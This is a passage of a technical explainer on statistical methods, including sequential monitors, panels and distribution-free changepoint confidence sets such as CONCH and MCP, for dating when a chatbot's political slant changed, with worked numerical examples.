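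A monitor that accumulates evidence can take much longer to detect a subtle change. If Stability Monitor's threshold were 20, a delay of 18 fingerprints would mean that the evidence grew by about 18% with each fingerprint, since $1.18^{18}$ is about 20. At one fingerprint every four hours, a change at noon on 1 September would trigger an alarm at noon on 4 September. If the provider had announced a new version on 3 September, anyone who took the alarm as the onset would blame a release that came two days after the change.

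The delay can be even longer because a product of e-values tends to shrink before the model changes, whereas Page's score cannot fall below zero. If the product had fallen to 0.1 before the change, it would have to grow 200-fold to reach 20. At 18% growth per fingerprint, that takes 32 fingerprints instead of 18.

After an alarm, an analyst should therefore look back through the saved replies to estimate when the change began. Newer methods can then give a confidence set for that date.

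### Combining a monitor with a slant panel

A monitor helps date a slant by shortening the gap between samples from days or weeks to hours. It can list the times when the system changed, but it cannot date a change in the slant rate itself. If a change that the monitor can detect caused the slant, the time the slant began must be on that list.

In the earlier example with eight sampling dates, the panel's 95% confidence set ran from day 31 to day 71. Suppose that an hourly monitor had also been running and had detected changes on days 12, 36 and 52. Day 12 is outside the set, so the 40-day range narrows to two candidate times, each known to within hours. The panel's answers are about 4.3 times as probable if the slant rate changed on day 52 as if it changed on day 36. If the two dates were equally plausible beforehand, the probability of day 52 is now about 81%.

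The shorter list is less certain than the panel's set. If $\beta$ is the probability that the monitor misses the change that started the slant, the probability that the true onset is among the remaining candidates is at least

$$1-0.05-\beta.$$

With a 20% chance of a miss, the guarantee falls from 95% to 75%. Nobody has measured $\beta$ for political changes. The benchmark used for log probability tracking and B3IT altered models by adding noise, removing weights or training them on ordinary conversations. These changes may be easier or harder to detect than training a model to favour its owner.

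A detected change can also fall inside the panel's range by coincidence. At the average rate of 0.86 changes per year, a 40-day range will contain an unrelated change about 9% of the time. For Fireworks AI, whose endpoints averaged 2.2 changes per year, the figure is about 21%. A single match is therefore fair evidence of a connection on a normally stable endpoint, but no evidence on one like DeepInfra's, which seemed to change at almost every check.

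The panel and the monitor work better together if an alarm from the monitor triggers an extra run of the panel. Saving a small set of political answers every day, and grading them only after an alarm, would provide answers from just before the change to compare with the new ones.

The grader needs its own monitor. Li proposes having the current grader regularly rescore a fixed set of human-labelled answers. A change in the chatbot cannot affect these answers, so a shift in their scores must come from the grader. When Li switched the grader from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the system being graded.

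A continuous record can also test claims of a silent update. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports that the same experiment on the dated snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06 gave opposite results in May and June 2026, with eight runs each time. It calls a silent model update the only plausible explanation, but a fault in the experimenters' software or in OpenAI's infrastructure could also have caused the difference. Log probability tracking found no change in this snapshot between June and December 2025. A similar record for May and June 2026 would have made it possible to check independently for an update.

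### Changes in slant that a monitor misses

An alarm does not show the political direction of a change, and many alarms have nothing to do with slant. Besides Parasail's hardware switch, Chauvin and colleagues flagged an endpoint where the text of the tokens had changed but their probabilities had not, probably because of a superficial edit to the software that converts tokens into text. Only the panel can show whether a given change affected political answers.

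A monitor that queries the API misses changes that affect only the consumer app, as does a panel run through the API. Both papers by Chauvin and colleagues cite the Grok incidents of 2025 as a reason for monitoring, but an hourly API monitor would have missed them if xAI did not add the same instructions to API requests. Outsiders can't easily check how closely the app and the API match. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the seven companies with both an API and a chatbot disclosed which dated snapshot the chatbot was using.

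Some changes affect only certain subjects. A new system prompt on the API would probably alter the reply to "x", but a filter that sends only questions about elections to another model would not. Adding a few political prompts to the monitor would help detect such a filter.

Web search is the hardest case, because new search results can change a chatbot's slant while the monitor correctly detects no change in the model. If the panel shows a clear shift when the monitor has detected no change, the analyst should check the saved search results, the filters and the grader before suspecting the model.

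## New confidence sets for the date of a change, 2025 to 2026

Most methods for giving a range for the date of a change need a model of the noise, such as Hinkley's binomial model, or a record long enough for approximations to hold. A chatbot panel often has neither, since it may cover only a dozen sampling dates and nobody knows how much its results vary from day to day. Since 2025, Aaditya Ramdas of Carnegie Mellon University and several co-authors have published confidence sets that keep their stated coverage for records of any length and for any distributions before and after the change.

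These sets still require the observations on each side of the change to be *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent answers are exchangeable if their slant rate is constant, but not if it is slowly rising.

### Shuffling each side of a candidate date

Hore and Ramdas call their method CONCH, for "conformal changepoint localization". Conformal methods judge an observation by how it ranks among comparable ones. CONCH tests the candidates one at a time. For a change after observation $t$, the analyst takes these steps:

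1. Calculate a score $S_t$ that is higher when a change at $t$ looks more plausible.
2. Shuffle the observations up to $t$ among themselves and the later ones among themselves, then recalculate the score. Repeat this for every possible shuffle, or for a random selection of them.
3. Calculate the p-value, which is the share of shuffles that score no higher than the real record:

$$p_t=\frac{\text{number of shuffles with } S_t(\text{shuffled})\le S_t(\text{real})}{\text{number of shuffles}}.$$

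4. Keep the candidate if its p-value is above 5%.

Suppose a panel of 20 questions ran on six dates and produced 2, 3, 1, 9, 11 and 10 slanted answers. A good score is the log-likelihood of a change at the candidate date minus the log-likelihood at the best-fitting date. Here a change fits best after the third date, with 6 slanted answers out of 60 up to then and 30 out of 60 afterwards. To test a change after the first date, the analyst keeps the first count in place and rearranges the other five in all 120 orders. In 12 of these, the two low counts again come before the three high ones, so the best split fits as well as it does in the real record. It fits worse in the other 108, so the p-value is 12/120, or 10%, and the candidate stays in the confidence set.

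The method is valid for the same reason as Siegmund's conditional test. If the candidate were the true change-point, every shuffled record would be as probable as the real one, so the real score would have at most a 5% chance of falling among the lowest 5%. This argument doesn't depend on the slant rates or the shape of any distribution. The method also needs no correction for testing many candidates, because the set misses the true change-point only if the test of that one candidate rejects it.

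The choice of score affects the size of the set but not its coverage, though a poor choice can make the set useless. The difference between the average before $t$ and the average after it stays the same however the analyst shuffles the observations on each side, so every candidate date gets a p-value of 100%. Giving more weight to observations near $t$ fixes this. The likelihood score avoids the problem because the analyst searches for the best-fitting date again in every shuffled record.

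An analyst can also build the score from an existing method. In one simulation with 500 observations and a change after the 200th, an ordinary bootstrap gave an interval from 180 to 224, and CONCH narrowed it to 197 to 205. When the noise had more extreme values than the bootstrap could handle well, the bootstrap interval widened to 140 to 258, while the CONCH interval was 196 to 202.

#### The experiment with text

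Hore and Ramdas also tested CONCH on 1,000 short film reviews, of which the first 400 were positive and the rest negative. They scored each review with DistilBERT, an existing small language model trained to classify sentiment. The 95% confidence set contained only positions 400 and 401.

They then made the change much subtler, from 60% positive reviews to 40%. The confidence set widened to 138 positions, from 326 to 463. This result is more useful for dating a slant, because a 20-point change is realistic. For comparison, Siegmund's approximation gives about 72 positions for a step of this size when both rates are known. One simulated record isn't enough to tell how much of the difference is due to chance, the classifier's mistakes or the weaker assumptions. At ten answers per date, 138 positions would be about 14 sampling dates.

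The classifier's mistakes do not affect coverage as long as it treats all reviews alike. The same applies to a chatbot's grader.

#### The earlier matrix method

CONCH improves on MCP ("matrix of conformal p-values"), an earlier method that Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025) introduced in *Offline changepoint localization using a matrix of conformal p-values*. For each candidate date, MCP goes through the observations on each side one at a time and ranks each among those already seen on that side. If nothing changed within a side, the ranks are spread evenly. MCP measures how uneven the ranks are on each side, converts the two results into p-values and combines them.

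The original proof established coverage but did not limit the size of the set, so in principle MCP could have returned nearly every date. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2025) showed in *Theoretical guarantees for change localization using conformal p-values* that, under mild conditions, the fraction of the record's dates in the set approaches zero as the record grows.

Hore and Ramdas compared the two methods on 1,000 normally distributed observations whose mean rose by two standard deviations after the 400th. MCP's set ran from 362 to 432, and CONCH's ran from 385 to 408 with a simple weighted average as its score. With a likelihood score, CONCH's set contained only 397, 398 and 400. Siegmund's approximation for known distributions also gives about three positions for this step, so CONCH lost little precision here by not assuming a model. MCP's set is probably wider because MCP tests for any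 unevenness within the data on either side of the candidate date, while CONCH directly compares the candidate with the date that fits best.

MCP's one remaining advantage is that it includes "no change" among its candidates, whereas CONCH assumes that a change occurred. If nothing changed, shuffling is valid at every candidate, and CONCH will keep at least 95% of them on average. A set that covers nearly the whole record may therefore mean that no change occurred.

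### What a panel with few dates can exclude

Because the answers from one date may share a disturbance, the cautious approach is to treat each date as a single observation and shuffle whole dates. There are $t!$ ways to order the dates before the candidate and $(n-t)!$ ways to order the later ones, so the smallest possible p-value is

$$p_{\min}=\frac{1}{t!\,(n-t)!}.$$

With four dates, the smallest possible p-value is 1/4 for the middle candidate and 1/6 for the other two, so no candidate can be excluded at the 5% level, even with a million answers per date. With five dates, the p-value could fall to 1/24, or 4.2%, for the first and last candidates, but no lower than 1/12 for the middle two. At least six dates are needed before every candidate could be excluded. With six, the minimums are 1/120 for the first and last candidates, 1/48 for the second and fourth, and 1/36 for the middle one.

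The p-values reach these minimums only if the real order scores lower than every other order, which rarely happens with a simple step in the slant rate. In the six-date example, the p-values for the five candidate gaps are 10%, 25%, 100%, 25% and 10%. All five gaps stay in the 95% set, although the slant rate rose from 10% to 50%. Many shuffles fit as well as the real record because a step puts the low counts before the high ones but doesn't affect the order within either group.

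Suppose that every date after the change has clearly more slanted answers than every date before it, and that the change came after date $k$. With the likelihood score, an earlier candidate $t$ has a p-value of

$$p_t=1\Big/\binom{n-t}{k-t},$$

and for a later candidate it is $1/\binom{t}{k}$. For a change in the middle of the record, this gives:

| Sampling dates | Smallest possible p-value, middle candidate | Gaps left in the 95% set |
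|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/4 | 3 of 3 |
| 6 | 1/36 | 5 of 5 |
| 8 | 1/576 | 5 of 7 |
| 10 | 1/14,400 | 3 of 9 |
| 38 | close to zero | 1 of 37 |

Ten dates are much better than six, but narrowing the confidence set to a single gap between dates takes 19 dates on each side of the change. If a clean step came in the middle of the 36 weekly rounds of "Changing Tunes", the set would still contain three gaps, or three weeks.

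A different score can't remove this limit. Hore and Ramdas proved that every confidence set with this kind of distribution-free guarantee is a version of CONCH with some score. No score can put more than 5% of the shuffles in the excluded group. If a quarter of the shuffles fit as well as the real record and are equally probable, the candidate can be excluded at most a fifth of the time.

#### Shuffling single answers

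Shuffling the 120 individual answers in the six-date example gives a far smaller confidence set. The p-values of the four wrong candidates all fall below 1%, so only the gap between the third and fourth dates remains. The set shrinks because the analyst is now treating each date as 20 separate pieces of evidence, which is correct only if the answers from one date share no disturbance.

Suppose a temporary fault on the third date, before the slant began, had made the chatbot give 9 slanted answers instead of 1. Shuffling single answers would then give the true gap a p-value below 2% and wrongly exclude it, while shuffling whole dates would give it a p-value of 33% and keep it. Shuffling whole dates, the more cautious version, is therefore usually the better default for chatbots.

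Shuffling whole dates is not enough when a disturbance lasts several days. Hore and Ramdas suggest using only observations far enough apart to be independent, counting outwards from each candidate date. If disturbances can last a week, as with Claude Opus 5, the analyst would use every seventh day. For 120 daily samples with a clean step in the middle, the confidence set would cover 15 days, compared with one day if all the dates were independent.

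#### Dates with unequal numbers of answers

Whole dates are not exchangeable if they have different numbers of answers. A rate based on 10 answers varies more than one based on 100, so an unusually high or low rate is more likely on the date with 10 answers. Swapping the two dates therefore changes the joint distribution. A round that stopped early, like several of AI Watchman's, also covers a different mix of prompts from a complete round.

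The simplest remedy is to use only the prompts that the chatbot answered on every date, with the same number of answers to each. If some dates have extra answers, the analyst can randomly choose which to keep. This discards data, but extra answers per date add little once the step is clear. If one date has very few answers, dropping that date may be better than cutting all the others to match, as long as the analyst bases the decision on the number of answers and not their content.

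### Confidence sets after an alarm

CONCH and MCP assume that the length of the record was fixed in advance. A monitor breaks this assumption because it stops when the latest answers look unusual.

Imagine a monitor that asks a chatbot one question a day and stops at the first slanted answer. The chatbot never gives one before the change, and gives one 2% of the time afterwards. The record at the alarm always consists of clean answers followed by a single slanted one. For a candidate with $r$ answers between it and the end of the record, the slanted answer comes last in one shuffle out of $r$, so CONCH gives a p-value of $1/r$. The supposed 95% set is always the last 19 gaps before the alarm. It contains the true change only if the alarm came within 19 days, which happens with probability

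$$1-0.98^{19}\approx 32\%.$$

The error arises because most of the shuffled records could never have occurred. If the slanted answer had come earlier, the monitor would have stopped earlier.

*Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization* describes confidence sets that account for the stopping rule. It reports that, in its experiments, older sets designed for Page's CUSUM contained the true change less often than they should. But its method requires the analyst to specify two separate groups of possible distributions, one for before the change and one for after. For a chatbot, this could mean assuming a slant rate below 15% before the change and above 25% after it.

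Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection*, removed that requirement. To find out whether a candidate is too early, they start at the candidate and move forward to the alarm, ranking each new observation among those since the candidate. Each rank becomes a number $p$ between 0 and 1. If the candidate is right, these numbers are independent and evenly spread, so nobody could profit by betting on whether the next one will be high or low. The method makes such bets anyway. It starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after each observation by

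$$1+\lambda(p-0.5),$$

where $\lambda$ lies between −1 and 1 and depends only on earlier results. If the candidate is right, each multiplier is an e-value, so the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever exceeding 20, whenever the monitor stops. A large stake is therefore evidence that the observations since the candidate include some from before the change. To find out whether a candidate is too late, the method bets in the same way while moving backwards from it.

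The final step corrects for the chance that a monitor would have raised a false alarm before the candidate date. In the formula, $r_t$ is the probability that the monitor would still have been running on that date if no change had occurred. The method excludes the date only when the stake exceeds $1/(0.05\,r_t)$. For $r_t=0.5$, the threshold rises from 20 to 40. For monitors that also use conformal ranks, $r_t$ doesn't depend on the chatbot's usual behaviour, so an analyst can estimate it by running the monitor on random numbers.

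Combining the forward and backward tests, each at 5%, gives a 90% confidence set. Saha and Ramdas tried this on images of handwritten digits that switched from 3s to 7s at the 400th image, and the set ran from images 395 to 400. In a harder version, the share of 7s rose from 20% to 80%, and the set ran from 396 to 407.

The forward test is also useful alone. In another experiment, a production line switched from white wine to red at the 400th sample. The earliest sample in the 90% set was the 387th, so the first 386 could be counted as white wine with 90% confidence. Someone studying a chatbot could use such a limit to choose old answers that can safely be treated as predating the slant.

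The 90% coverage applies to cases where the alarm comes after a real change. A set of dates before the alarm is always wrong when the alarm is false, so if a monitor is certain to raise a false alarm eventually, no such set can guarantee a fixed coverage across all cases. If the monitor has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, the overall coverage is at least 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5%.

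These sets are poorly suited to sparse panels. One bet can multiply the stake by at most 1.5, so the stake needs at least eight observations to exceed 20 ($1.5^7$ is about 17). A weekly panel that treats each date as one observation could never exclude a candidate date from the last seven weeks for being too early. In practice it would need more time, because the direction of the bets has to be estimated from the data.

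Preventing the problem is easier. A researcher can set the panel's end date in advance and keep to it whatever the answers look like, or use a separate monitor with its own prompts to decide when to stop. If random variation in the monitor's replies is unrelated to that in the panel's answers, the stopping rule doesn't favour any particular order of the panel's results, and CONCH remains valid. A disturbance that affects both the monitor and the panel on the same day would break this condition.

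### Several changes, temporary episodes and gradual ramps

All the methods above assume a single lasting change. If there were several, no date splits the record into two exchangeable parts, and the coverage guarantee no longer applies. CONCH's output doesn't flag this problem. With the likelihood score, the best-fitting date always has a p-value of 100%, so the set is never empty. The set will usually surround the largest change and may leave out the others.

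#### Several changes in a fortnight

Suppose a company changes its chatbot four times within two weeks, much as xAI did with Grok's prompt in July 2025, while a researcher runs a panel every day. The 14 dates have 13 gaps between them, so there are 715 possible arrangements of the four changes. Hore and Ramdas describe an extension that tests each arrangement by shuffling the dates within its five segments. The resulting set of arrangements keeps the 95% guarantee if the number of changes is known. A computer can easily test 715 arrangements, but the number grows too quickly to test them all for long records.

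For those, Hore and Ramdas first use another method to estimate roughly where the changes are, then cut the record halfway between them and run CONCH on each piece. They tested this on 1,500 observations with four changes. Dandapanthula and Ramdas had used the same design to test MCP:

| True change | CONCH | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 145 to 152 | 111 to 163 |
| 500 | 483 to 515 | 444 to 541 |
| 820 | 820 to 821 | 807 to 846 |
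| 1100 | 1084 to 1103 | 1072 to 1163 |

The guarantee is weaker here because the same data determine both the cuts and the confidence sets, and a bad first estimate can leave two changes in one piece. This approach also fails for the fortnight of daily samples, because each piece would contain only three or four dates, too few to exclude anything when working with whole dates.

SMUCE, a method from 2014, was designed for records with several steps. It finds the smallest number of steps that fits the record over both short and long stretches, and gives a range of dates for each step. Dandapanthula and Ramdas note that its coverage holds only in large samples and for a particular family of distributions. This family includes the binomial, so SMUCE can analyse counts of slanted answers, but with only 14 dates its ranges would be approximate.

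#### Temporary episodes

Suppose the slant rate is 10% on four dates, 50% on the next four and 10% again on the last four. A model that allows only one change fits equally well whether the change is placed at the start or the end of the 50% period, so CONCH gives both dates a p-value of 100%. An analyst could easily mistake them for two estimates of when the slant began, although the second is when it ended.

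A better method estimates the start and end together by comparing the answers inside each possible window with all the answers outside it. For each window, the analyst shuffles the dates inside it among themselves and the dates outside it among themselves. The shuffling argument still works if the chatbot really returned to its earlier state. If the company's repair left the chatbot in a third state, as happened with Grok, the analyst needs a model with two separate steps.

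#### Gradual ramps

Suppose the slant rate is 10% until day 30 of a 120-day record, rises steadily to 50% by day 90 and then stays there. The best-fitting single step is at day 60, a month after the rate began to rise. Collecting more answers would narrow CONCH's set around day 60, so the set would look precise but exclude the true start of the rise. MCP is more likely to reveal the mistake. Every candidate date has a trend before it, after it or both, so with enough data MCP should exclude them all, and an empty set is a clear sign that the single-step model is wrong.

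A fitted slope describes this record better. The analyst fits a level rate, a straight rise and a second level rate, then reports the rise as about 0.67 percentage points per day. However, this still doesn't determine the onset, because several definitions are reasonable:

| Definition of onset | Day |
|---|---|
| The rate begins to rise | 30 |
| The rate is 5 points above its old level | 37 or 38 |
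| The rate has doubled | 45 |
| The rise is half complete | 60 |
| The rate reaches its new level | 90 |

More data can make each of these dates more precise, but can't determine which one to call the onset, because that depends on the purpose. Someone looking for the cause needs the date the slant first shifted, while someone studying the effect on readers may care more about when it became large enough to matter.

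The first movement is also the hardest to date. Three days into this rise, the rate is only 12%, and telling 12% from 10% takes thousands of answers. The day when the rate crosses a stated threshold is easier to estimate. Its error is roughly

$$\text{error in the date}\approx\frac{\text{error in the rate}}{\text{slope}}.$$

If the fitted rate near the threshold has a standard error of 2 points, the date has a standard error of 3 days. If the same rise took a year, the slope would be 0.11 points per day and the date's standard error would be about 18 days. The analyst should choose the threshold before looking at the results, since the definitions in the table give dates up to 60 days apart.

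When a panel has long sampling gaps, the distinction may not matter, because a rise that begins and ends between two sampling dates looks exactly like a step, and every definition places the onset in the same gap.

A ramp can also consist of many separate steps. If a company moves its users to a new version in stages, as Mistral did in September 2026, a panel run from hundreds of accounts would show a gradual rise even though each account changed on a single day. The researcher can then estimate a date for each account and report when the first and the median account changed.
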